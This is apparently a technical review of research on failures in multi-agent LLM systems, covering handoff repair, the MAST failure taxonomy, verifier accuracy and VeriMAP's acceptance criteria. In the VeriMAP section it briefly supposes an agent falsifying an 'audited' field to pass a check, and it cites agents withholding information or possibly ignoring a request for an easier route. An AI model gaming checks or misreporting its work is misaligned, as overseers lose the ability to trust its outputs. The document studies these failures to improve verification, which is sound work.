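That instruction makes sense for a finding such as "the bug is in this file", which the receiver can test. It would be risky for a condition such as "do not send this without approval", because the receiver might decide it is open to question. A handoff should make clear which statements the receiver may revise and which it must obey.

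### Finding and repairing broken handoffs

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, built a controller that looks for broken handoffs during a run. It starts from a contract that lists the facts the task requires and which agent must supply each one. As the agents work, the controller records in a graph which agents produced, received and used each fact. It checks for required facts that have not appeared, facts that went to the wrong agent, and facts that an agent received but did not use.

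The controller can then ask the sender for the missing fact, fetch it from a source the receiver is allowed to see, or add it to the message. It then checks the graph again and, if the gap remains, discards the repair and sends the original message.

Many gaps do no harm, and a repair can distract an agent that was doing well. To decide when to intervene, Su and colleagues deliberately broke handoffs in practice runs and continued each run with and without a repair. They scored each type of repair as

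u = h − 0.25n − 2x − 0.25c

where h, n and x are the shares of runs that the repair helped, left unchanged and harmed, and c is its cost, set to 1 here. A repair is allowed only if u is positive, the rate of harm is at most 5% and there are at least five practice cases.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adding available evidence to the message helped in 12 of 25 runs and harmed none. This gave u = 0.48 − 0.13 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the controller could use it. Asking the sender helped in only 8 of 52 runs and gave u = −0.31, so the controller could not use that option.

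The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on SILO-Bench, which tests how agents exchange information, and TeamBench, where agents have separate roles.

| Model and benchmark | No repair | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SILO-Bench | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, TeamBench | 48.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, SILO-Bench | 68.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, TeamBench | 46.7 | 52.2 |

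Choosing which gaps to repair seems to matter. Of the repairs the controller decided against, 87.5% would not have changed the outcome. When the controller repaired every gap it could, DeepSeek's success rate on SILO-Bench fell to 56.7%, below its rate with no repairs, although that difference could be due to chance.

Su and colleagues also tried AgentAsk's method of asking questions at handoffs, with the agents' own model as the questioner. It improved results on TeamBench by two to four points but lowered them on SILO-Bench by two to three. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that most of AgentAsk's benefit came from training the questioner to ask helpful questions.

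The results for BRIDGE are less clear than the table suggests. With GPT-5.6 Terra on SILO-Bench, the controller rewrote no messages and asked no questions, so those repairs can't explain the 8.9-point gain. The paper's headline figure of 2.0% extra tokens for that model excludes the tokens the controller used for diagnosis. With those included, token use rose by 20.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50.5% for DeepSeek.

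It is also only modestly good at detecting broken handoffs. On 562 traces from older multi-agent systems, half of them with a broken handoff, its best F1 score was 69.8%. Labeling every handoff as broken would give an F1 of 66.7% (50% precision and 100% recall).

The method also depends on what the contract lists. In case B, the controller could notice the missing note only if someone had listed the audit status of each figure as a required fact before the work began.

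### Passing on everything

Because summaries lose information, a designer might pass on the full record instead. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified. One model began a task and another from the same family took over partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol.

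The second model always kept the first one's changes to the code. It also received the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it, or nothing more. The team measured how much of the stronger model's advantage the pair achieved:

quality recovered = (pair's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate) / (stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate)

A score of 0% means the pair did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger model alone. The table leaves out the summaries.

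| Handoff | Claude: full record | Claude: code changes only | GPT: full record | GPT: code changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model to stronger | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger model to weaker | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's record, probably because its mistakes and dead ends misled them, while weaker models benefited from the stronger model's record. A message can therefore include all of the sender's information and still make a particular receiver perform worse.

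The full record was also expensive. Having Opus continue from Haiku's full record cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the abandoned attempt, and solved more tasks. With the GPT pair, continuing from the full record cost less than using Sol alone but solved fewer tasks.

The comparison covers only two pairs of models, with one run per task in each setup. The result may also be specific to coding. On web research questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of its advantage over Luna when it continued from Luna's full record, perhaps because a page one model found is still useful to another.

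Liu's agents also did well with a complete record from their predecessors. But that record described what happened in each attempt without the agents' reasoning, and the same model played every attempt. In the coding study, the record included another model's reasoning. Evidence may therefore be safer to pass on than a predecessor's interpretation of it, although neither study tested the two separately. In case B, the retrieval agent could send the relevant lines of the accounts, with their audit status, alongside the two figures.

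## Do the three checks leave a gap, and how large is it?

Agents misread instructions and lose information in handoffs, but this doesn't by itself show that the usual checks miss many such failures. The claim by Xu and colleagues rests on four premises:

1. The usual checks compare an output with the world, with itself or with a standard for the whole task.
2. An output can pass all three checks and still not be what the planner or the next agent needed.
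3. Such failures are common enough to matter.
4. The verifiers in use seldom catch them.

Examples can largely settle premises 1 and 2, which are about what the checks can detect, but premises 3 and 4 are about frequency, so testing them requires counts.

### Judges that see the instruction

Some of the usual checks of answer quality also partly check how the system interpreted the instruction. Lu and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues both had their verifiers assess whether the output did what the task asked. A judge prompted this way can reject a summary of every paragraph when the instruction asked for the key claim.

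Such a judge must also read the instruction correctly, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study for the company Toloka, de la Gueronniere (2026) ran 18 models on about 1,000 business tasks, usually five times each, and compared the resulting database records with an expert's answers. When two leading models from different developers failed the same task, they set at least one field to the same wrong value 74% of the time. The figure was 32% for the same models on unrelated tasks in the same domain.

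Choosing a judge from another company therefore probably removes only some of the shared misreadings. The evidence is indirect because these models were doing the work, not judging it. Some of their agreement may also come from ambiguous tasks.

### Outputs that pass all three checks

In case B, the retrieval agent's summary contains two true figures that don't conflict, and nobody has a reference answer for an intermediate summary. Suppose the writing agent then reports 12% growth without mentioning audits. The figures match the accounts, the calculation is valid, and the rate equals the reference answer. But the user asked for a growth rate based only on audited figures and didn't get one. This case shows that an output can pass all three checks and still fail its purpose.

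Case A is a weaker example because a reference answer of 12% shows that the 15% is wrong. On a benchmark, checking the final answer against a good reference stops a bad result whatever caused it, but real requests rarely come with a reference answer.

A final check can also come too late. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) describes a hypothetical travel system in which an agent reads a trip date of 14 June from a shared record. While the agent drafts the booking, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the flight for the 14th. A check against the current record would find the error, but nobody can recall a payment or an email that an agent has already sent.

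Detecting a wrong answer also doesn't show which step to redo. At its best, the attribution method that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested found the responsible step in only a third of failed runs.

### How MAST counted failures

Much of the evidence on how often failures occur comes from MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Ishfaq and Melo drew on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six experts examined 150 traces from five systems to build it. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. They started without a list of failures, described the faults they saw, grouped similar ones, and continued until further traces produced no new kinds.

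Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, five at a time, and the team revised the definitions over three rounds. Agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but the annotators had just settled the definitions together. Human agreement was 0.79 on traces from two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 on a held-out sample. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and they had also marked 83% of the failures it found.

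The traces all came from models that are now old: GPT-4o (721), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (323), the open models Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B (200 each), GPT-4o mini (168), and GPT-4 (30).

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design (44.2%), inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) and task verification (23.5%). These percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of runs, which can each contain several failures.

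### Which of these are misreadings or lost messages?

The table sorts the failure modes one by one, using Cemri and colleagues' definitions, because the 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment doesn't measure the gap. The largest mode in that category, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between what an agent concludes and what it then does, which can happen with no other agent involved. Some likely misreadings fall under system design instead.

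| MAST mode | Share of failures | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Interpretation |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Interpretation or disobedience |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Interpretation or disobedience |
| Drifts from the task | 7.4% | Interpretation or loss of focus |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | Handoff |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Handoff |
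| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Handoff or memory fault |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Handoff or memory fault |
| Verifies nothing or too little | 8.2% | Verification |
| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | Verification |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | Control of the run |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Control of the run |
| Repeats steps | 15.7% | Control of the run |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Execution |

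The three modes that fit best (not asking, withholding and ignoring) make up about 10% of the failures. Adding every doubtful mode raises the share to about 35%.

In one handoff failure, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing.

The doubtful failure modes are harder to classify. When a user asked ChatDev, a multi-agent system that writes software, for a Wordle game without a fixed word bank, the program it produced still used one. The final program doesn't show whether the agents misread the request or understood it and took the easier route.

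Even the handoff modes are hard to tell apart. Cemri and colleagues note that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another agent ignored it, or the system lost part of the history. Some modes with similar symptoms also tended to occur together (correlations of up to 0.63), so an automatic annotator may confuse them.

### Why another taxonomy gives different shares

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, built a larger taxonomy of 65 failure types from 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from public discussions and code changes on GitHub. When they matched their types to MAST's modes, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers had no MAST counterpart.

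A difference in scope partly explains that result. MAST covers multi-agent systems, while Li and colleagues include single agents, broken tools and faulty infrastructure. The most common type on GitHub, at 26.3%, is the failure of an external tool or programming interface, which has nothing to do with whether agents understand one another. All 14 MAST modes also have at least one counterpart among the 65 types, and MAST has finer categories for coordination failures.

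The matching by type is rough. The team also inspected 50 random GitHub failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Matching by type had put that number at 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures.

The source of the records matters at least as much as the labels. External tool failures make up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers. Developers tend to report faults they can see, such as a crash or a rejected request. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs with wrong results often finish without an error signal. An agent that looks up the wrong year would produce no error message, so the mistake might never appear in a bug report. Li and colleagues warn that their shares don't measure how often each failure occurs in use, and most of their GitHub records date from before June 2025.

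The share of each type of failure also depends on how a system connects its agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that each kept their own context, and they write that three MAST failure modes don't arise in such systems: repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation. Those three modes account for 20.7% of the failures in MAST. They also saw failures that MAST doesn't include, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do. Khan likewise says that taxonomies such as MAST largely lack failures like the outdated flight date, because current benchmarks seldom have agents compete to change shared data.

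The same behaviour can fall into different categories depending on the labelling rule. Pitre and colleagues count a drifting answer as a failure of consensus if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and as a failure of recovery if it pulls agents away from a correction they already had. In *MAESTRO*, judges with the same final response and reference answer disagreed about the detailed cause of failure. The share of misunderstandings in *MASIF* is low, at 2.8%, partly because its definition of a misunderstanding excludes errors that decided the outcome.

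Failure counts can vary greatly with the system and model. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and another coding system, MetaGPT, on 100 tasks each with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs of ChatDev and three of MetaGPT. With CodeLlama-7B, the same two systems averaged 6.9 failure labels per run, compared with 2.5 with Qwen. Across these 400 runs, CodeLlama accounted for 82 of the 96 cases of ignored input and 59 of the 61 restarted conversations. CodeLlama, the weakest model in MAST, therefore contributes more to the pooled shares than its 200 traces suggest.

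### Whether stronger models misread less

The CodeLlama results support the objection that better models will close much of the gap, and so does a newer count. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent lost its conversation history in none of the Gemini runs, 7% of the Kimi runs and 24% of the GPT-OSS runs.

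However, each run used one agent with tools, so the count shows almost nothing about handoffs between agents. It suggests that stronger models forget less, which should help when a receiving agent has the information but forgets it.

Misreadings may be harder to fix. In the Toloka test, de la Gueronniere compared older and newer versions of the same models. The newer version reliably solved 16% to 49% of the tasks that the older one had passed in only some runs, but only 1% to 7% of those that the older one had failed in every run. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to record a refund for a guest whose rental had fewer bedrooms than advertised. It paid $313 in all five runs but classified the refund as "full", which matched the expert's answer, in three runs and as "partial" in the other two.

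De la Gueronniere concludes that agents don't understand what counts as correct under a company's policy. The refund example fits that explanation, but a model can fail a task every time for other reasons, such as a long calculation or an error in the expert's answer. Tasks that a model always fails are also probably harder than those it sometimes passes, so a lower rate of improvement on them is to be expected. The results show that upgrades leave many failures in place, but they don't show that all of those failures are misreadings of policy.

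Tests with newer models don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *AM-Bench*, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, agents given incomplete instructions rarely asked a question. However capable an agent is, it can't use a caveat it never received unless it has another way to find out.

### Failures that change nothing

Another objection is that many of these failures are harmless. Pitre and colleagues found errors in most of their successful debates, so a count of failures in traces overstates how many affect the result.

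Cemri and colleagues tried to separate harmful modes from harmless ones by comparing successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. They describe withholding information as a critical fault because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But the published percentages correspond to one case in 20 failed ChatDev runs and one in 18 failed MetaGPT runs, with none in the 22 successful runs of the two systems. If withholding had no effect on success, the chance that both cases would fall among the 38 failed runs is

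(38 / 60) × (37 / 59) = 40%

So these runs can't show whether withholding is fatal. Agents failed to ask for clarification once in each of the four groups, which gives no sign that this was fatal.

Pitre and colleagues found that persistent wrong framing was much more common in failed debates than in successful ones, but that label covers more than misreadings. The best evidence that lost information can change an outcome comes from experiments in which researchers restored it. Forbidden actions stopped when Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs, although they had damaged the handoffs on purpose.

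A damaged message that causes no harm at first may cause harm later if another agent relies on it. The objection that harmless failures don't matter is stronger for a system that runs a task once and discards its messages.

### Whether verifiers catch them

Verification failures make up 17.3% of the failures in MAST, not counting runs that stopped too early. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. In ChatDev, one chess program passed review without being tested against the rules of chess.

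The team then changed ChatDev so that it stopped only when a senior agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review. They describe this as a check of the task's high-level objective. Successful tasks rose from eight to 13 of 32 (25.0% to 40.6%). The change also gave the agents more rounds to revise their work, so better checking may explain only part of the gain.

Newer models still verify badly. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) also used MAST in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* to study agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. However, this association follows partly from how the label is defined, because a run in which an agent approves a wrong answer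 counts as both failed and incorrectly verified.

These findings show that verifiers miss many failures, but not that they miss misreadings and handoff failures more often than other errors. The chess program was simply faulty code. A verifier that misses 40% of every type of error performs poorly without being worse at catching any particular type.

The evidence for a blind spot is better for factual checks. In the study by Wen and colleagues, vaguer questions led to worse answers, but citation scores barely changed. No comparable result exists here for an LLM judge that sees the instruction. A direct test would give one judge outputs with known misreadings, omissions and factual errors, and measure how often it accepts each kind.

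### How large the gap could be

The MAST shares allow a rough calculation of what such a blind spot would cost. Take the strict verifier from the earlier table, which accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, with 60% of outputs right before any check. Now suppose that misreadings and handoff failures make up a share q of the wrong outputs, and that the verifier accepts a share m of those. Its overall rate of false acceptance is

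f = qm + 0.1(1 − q)

The table shows the percentage of accepted outputs that are right.

| Share of wrong outputs (q) | Verifier accepts all of them (m = 1) | Accepts half (m = 0.5) | Accepts 10%, as with other errors (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| 35% | 77% | 86% | 93% |

The gap makes a difference of at most 16 percentage points in this example, and none if the verifier catches these failures as well as it catches others. Both inputs are uncertain. MAST counts faults in runs, not wrong outputs, so its 10% and 35% are only stand-ins for q, and nobody has measured m for the usual mix of checks.

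The argument therefore shows that the three checks leave a gap, but not that existing verification "rarely" catches what they miss. The gap should be small where one agent answers a question that has a reliable reference answer. It is likely to be larger where agents pass summaries along a chain, the verifier sees only each subtask and its output, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

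## Checking work against stated requirements

A verifier that sees only a subtask and its output has to work out what counts as a good result. A designer can avoid this by having someone write acceptance criteria, the conditions an output must meet, before any agent starts work. In the revenue example, one criterion could be that both figures cover years ending on 30 June. The verifier then compares dates instead of interpreting the word "fiscal".

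Criteria can be in plain language, in code or in both. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long instructions, pairs each plain-language requirement with a short Python program that tests it. About 72% of its 824 criteria require something to be present at the end, such as a ticket assigned to the right person, and the rest require something to be absent, such as changes outside the task's scope. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks a constraint that appears only in a prompt below one that code checks, because the prompt alone doesn't make the model comply.

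### How VeriMAP works

In VeriMAP, the system that Xu and colleagues built to close the gap they describe, the planner writes the criteria together with the plan. For each subtask, the plan contains

- an instruction for the executor,
- the inputs, each with a name and the subtask that produces it,
- the names of the outputs, and
- a set of checks.

Executors return their outputs as JSON with named fields, so a later subtask can refer to a value such as "revenue_2025" without searching for it in a paragraph.

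The planner can write a check as a Python program or as an instruction to an LLM judge. Its prompt calls for checks of the output's structure and content, and of edge cases such as an empty list. Instructions to the judge are for qualities that code can't easily test, such as whether a summary mentions a certain topic.

The run then proceeds as follows:

1. The executor receives its instruction and the outputs of the subtasks it depends on.
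2. The verifier runs every check, and the output passes only if it passes all of them.
3. If a check fails, the executor tries again, with its earlier output and the reason for the failure. By default it gets three attempts.
4. If the third attempt fails, the planner reads the old plan and a record of the failure, and writes a new plan. The run starts again from the beginning, with a default limit of five rounds.

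Retries seem to work better when agents are told specifically why their work failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from earlier ones. When told only that verification had failed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round and 54–59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejections without details.

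VeriMAP's executors don't normally see the user's request, so the planner has to put every relevant part of it into the instructions and checks. The planner's prompt does allow the planner to list the request as an input to a subtask.

### Two criteria for the revenue example

Suppose the planner knows that the company's fiscal years end on 30 June and that the user wants audited figures. It could write this check for the retrieval agent:

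```python
for year in ("2024", "2025"):
    figure = outputs["revenue"][year]
    assert figure["period_end"] == year + "-06-30"
    assert figure["audited"] or year in outputs["no_audited_figure"]
```

The first `assert` line requires each figure to cover a year that ends on 30 June. The second requires each figure to be audited, unless the agent lists that year as having no audited figure.

| Criterion | Case A: calendar-year figures | Case B: audit note left out |
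|---|---|---|
| The period ends on 30 June | Fails, because the periods end on 31 December | Passes |
| Audited, or listed as having no audited figure | Depends on the audit status of the calendar-year figures | Fails until the agent reports the gap |

In case B, the summary has no audit field, so the program stops with an error. The agent then has to fill in the field and list the year that has no audited figure. The writing agent receives that list as a named input but could still ignore it, so the planner needs another criterion requiring the final answer to tell the user that an audited figure is missing.

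Without its exception, the audit criterion would require two audited figures, and no honest output could pass because one of them doesn't exist. The system would use up its retries and new plans, or the agent might change "false" to "true" to pass. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for tasks such as "do X, or report that X is impossible", where a criterion counts only if its condition applies.

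The program also relies on what the agent writes, so an agent that copies calendar-year revenue and labels it "2025-06-30" would pass. To catch this, the planner could add a plain-language check in which the verifier opens the accounts and compares the dates. VeriMAP's LLM verifier has the same tools as the executors, and its prompt requires it to use them to confirm claims.

### Results against a generic verifier

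Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with single agents and with two other planning systems, MAP and MAP-V. MAP splits up the task but has no checks. MAP-V adds a generic verifier, an LLM with tools that judges each output against the subtask's instruction. In all three planning systems, GPT-4.1 wrote the plan and the weaker GPT-4o mini carried it out. GPT-4o mini was also the LLM verifier.

MultiHopRAG's questions require facts from several news articles. HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard test programming, and GSM8K and Olympiads test mathematics. The planner couldn't see the benchmarks' own tests when it wrote its checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

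| Test | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | MAP | MAP-V | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 61.2 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 81.1 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.0 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K | 90.0 | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads | 25.0 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five tests, but some of its leads are small. Its lead of 0.4 points over GPT-4.1 alone on Olympiads amounts to two problems out of 500, and its lead of four points on BigCodeBench-Hard amounts to three tasks out of 74. It also generally cost roughly a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent.

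VeriMAP's lead over MAP-V is larger, about 12 points on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. Part of this lead may come from VeriMAP's named fields rather than its criteria, because MAP-V is built on MAP, which has no structured inputs and outputs.

Splitting up the work can also introduce errors that the checks then have to correct. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini solved 90.0% of problems alone, but MAP, which splits them up, solved only 57.2%. VeriMAP solved 93.6%, which is 36.4 percentage points more than MAP but only 3.6 more than GPT-4o mini alone.

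The results were less consistent with other planners. GPT-4o mini was again the executor.

| Test | o3 alone | MAP-V, o3 plans | VeriMAP, o3 plans | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | MAP-V, Sonnet plans | VeriMAP, Sonnet plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 31.8 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval | 95.5 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 39.2 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
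| GSM8K | 95.6 | 89.6 | 95.6 | 61.4 | 84.6 | 95.6 |
| Olympiads | 58.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.7 |

On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP scored 10 points lower than MAP-V with o3 and 14 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model does very well on a dataset, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem directly. That could explain why Claude did better alone, but not why MAP-V did better than VeriMAP with the same planner.

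The type of check may be part of the reason. On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 ran an average of 7.4 plain-language checks and 0.25 Python checks per task, so GPT-4o mini judged nearly everything. The planner also had to specify what a good answer would contain before any agent had read the articles. VeriMAP beat MAP-V by the widest margins on hard programming and mathematics, where it relied mostly on Python checks.

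Claude's 61.4% on GSM8K is a poor baseline. In the conference version of the paper, Xu and colleagues attribute the score mainly to prompts written for GPT-4.1, not to weak mathematics. That version also includes results with the open model gpt-oss-120b as planner. VeriMAP beat the same model working alone on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 11.8 points, and trailed it by 0.4 points on GSM8K.

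All of these models are now old. Stronger planners would probably write better criteria, but stronger single agents also need plans less.

### How many wrong answers passed

The paper also reports false acceptances and false rejections for both verifiers, but doesn't say what the percentages are shares of. They look like shares of all tasks, because VeriMAP solved 93.6% of GSM8K problems and had 6.4% false acceptances, which add up to 100%. MAP-V's figures for BigCodeBench-Hard, 28.38% and 71.62%, also add up to 100%.

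If so, dividing the false acceptances by the share of wrong answers gives the fraction of wrong answers that passed. The last two columns show this fraction.

| Test | VeriMAP: false acceptances / rejections | MAP-V: false acceptances / rejections | Wrong answers that passed, VeriMAP | Wrong answers that passed, MAP-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% / 4.8% | 18.8% / 14.2% | 97% | 84% |
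| HumanEval | 2.1% / 18.6% | 13.5% / 0.7% | – | – |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% / 21.6% | 71.6% / 0.0% | 39% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% / 0.4% | 12.8% / 1.8% | 100% | 98% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% / 1.0% | 65.4% / 1.4% | 94% | 92% |

On this reading, every wrong answer left on GSM8K had passed VeriMAP's checks. Users therefore couldn't use acceptance to tell right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K, because 93.6% of accepted answers were right, the same percentage as for all answers.

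The table leaves out errors that the checks caught and the executor fixed. The system keeps trying until an output passes or it runs out of attempts, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that passed. VeriMAP solved 93.6% of GSM8K and 41.2% of Olympiads with replanning, compared with 89.2% and 32.0% without it.

VeriMAP's checks were much stricter on code. On BigCodeBench-Hard they rejected most of the wrong answers, while MAP-V's rejected none, but they also rejected about 53% of the right answers. Of the answers that passed, 45% were right, compared with 40.5% of all answers, so the verifier gain was less than five points.

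Requiring every check to pass makes it more likely that correct work will be rejected. VeriMAP ran an average of 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. If 14 independent checks each accept correct work 95% of the time, all 14 will accept it only 49% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest weighting the checks differently, but they didn't test this.

The assumption about the denominator may not hold throughout. On HumanEval, MAP-V has more false acceptances (13.5%) than wrong answers (11.0%), which is impossible if both are shares of the same tasks. The BigCodeBench-Hard figures also imply that 58% of VeriMAP's runs ended in rejection. If those runs had all used five rounds, the average would be at least 3.3 rounds per task, but the paper reports 1.85. The team may have set a limit below five rounds or counted something else.

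### An error that a written check caught

One example from the Olympiads set shows how a specific criterion can help. The problem gives the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

and asks whether some value of x is never a solution, whatever a is. Solving for a gives

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

The denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so the executors in both systems answered that neither value can be a solution. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every a. At x = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is the only value that cannot be a solution.

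MAP-V's verifier received only the previous step's result, that the denominator is zero at both values, and it accepted the answer. VeriMAP's plan also sent the original equation to the last step. The planner's Python check substituted each proposed value into that equation and rejected any value that made the equation true for some a. The check rejected −2, and the executor corrected its answer on the next attempt.

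The example supports stating criteria in advance and sending the verifier the information it needs. However, the error was an invalid inference. Both executors understood the question, and the messages preserved everything the executor needed to find its mistake by substitution.

### Whether VeriMAP closes the gap

The rest of the evaluation has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues measured how often the final answer was right, but didn't count coordination errors, such as agents misreading instructions or losing information between steps. *Why Agent Coordination Fails and How VERIMAP Improves Reliability*, a summary from Megagon Labs, which developed the system, concludes that local checks reduce these errors. To test that, someone would need to label the runs of MAP-V and VeriMAP by type of failure.

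Named fields and explicit criteria should help with some handoff failures, but they help less if the information in a field is out of date. Khan points out that VeriMAP checks each output, but not whether the agents share a current and consistent view of the data.

A planner that misreads the user's request also writes the wrong criteria. If it takes "fiscal" to mean "calendar", the check in the revenue example ends in

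```python
assert figure["period_end"] == year + "-12-31"
```

If the planner misreads the user's request and bases its criteria on that misreading, an executor that makes the same mistake passes and one that finds the right figures fails. After three failures, the same planner writes a new plan and will probably repeat the error. Checking work against the planner's criteria can therefore catch cases where the executor misread the planner, but not cases where the planner misread the user.

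### Who should write the criteria

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) make a similar point about agents that write both a program and its tests. They propose a "Verification Contract" that lists what someone must demonstrate before the program is released. The contract also records unclear points as open questions, such as whether an administrator may read every document. A person approves it before any code is written.

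Their experiment tested part of this idea, using a written specification but no approved contract. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote its own tests. Another copy of the model, with no access to the builder's conversation, then wrote tests in two stages, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. The team planted 46 faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of them on average, and the separate verifier's caught 95.4%. A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, caught 85.1%, the same as the builder, so keeping the verifier out of the builder's conversation mattered more here than using a different model.

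The separate verifier was also better at noticing ambiguity. The team had deliberately left five points open in one specification. Verifiers working from the specification alone raised two of them in most runs, and the builder never raised either. One of the two was whether an empty identifier was valid.

The study shows that agents write incomplete tests for their own work. But none of the builder's programs was wrong, so the study includes no case in which a program and its tests were based on the same misreading of the requirements.

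Models can also write wrong criteria even when the builder hasn't misread anything. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes "phantom criteria", requirements that a model adds but the task never stated, so agents that complete the task fail the check. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) separates tests that are based on a misread sentence or require an exact value that doesn't matter from tests that fail because the specification is vague or misleading. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

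If work must pass every criterion, even a few wrong criteria can block a lot of good work. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7% of the separate verifier's tests were themselves wrong, but those tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs even after the team fixed a fault in its own test software. The builder could dispute a failed test, and in one run it did so and correctly identified the software fault. VeriMAP has no such step, so an executor that fails a wrong check can only try again.

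Asking another agent to review work without written criteria isn't a good substitute for checking it against stated requirements. Cuadron and Gupta had ten current models review finished code, half of which was wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the right ones.

### Requirement manifests

VeriMAP's planner writes separate criteria for every subtask, so it can drop part of the user's request at each one. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the user's requirements once into a list called a requirement manifest, passes it along with the handoffs, and checks the final decision against it. This should prevent some losses that a system would otherwise have to repair in individual messages.

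Each item in the manifest has two parts, a sentence copied word for word from the request and a condition that a program can evaluate. One of their requests concerns access to a company's computer systems and includes the sentence "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0." The condition is

security_review = 1 ⇒ vendor_vpn = 0

where ⇒ means "implies". A decision that sets both to 1 breaks it.

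The process has five steps:

1. An orchestrator reads the request and writes the quotes and conditions.
2. A program deletes any item whose quote isn't in the request or whose condition it can't evaluate.
3. Two workers receive the manifest and propose values for different settings.
4. Another agent merges the proposals into a decision.
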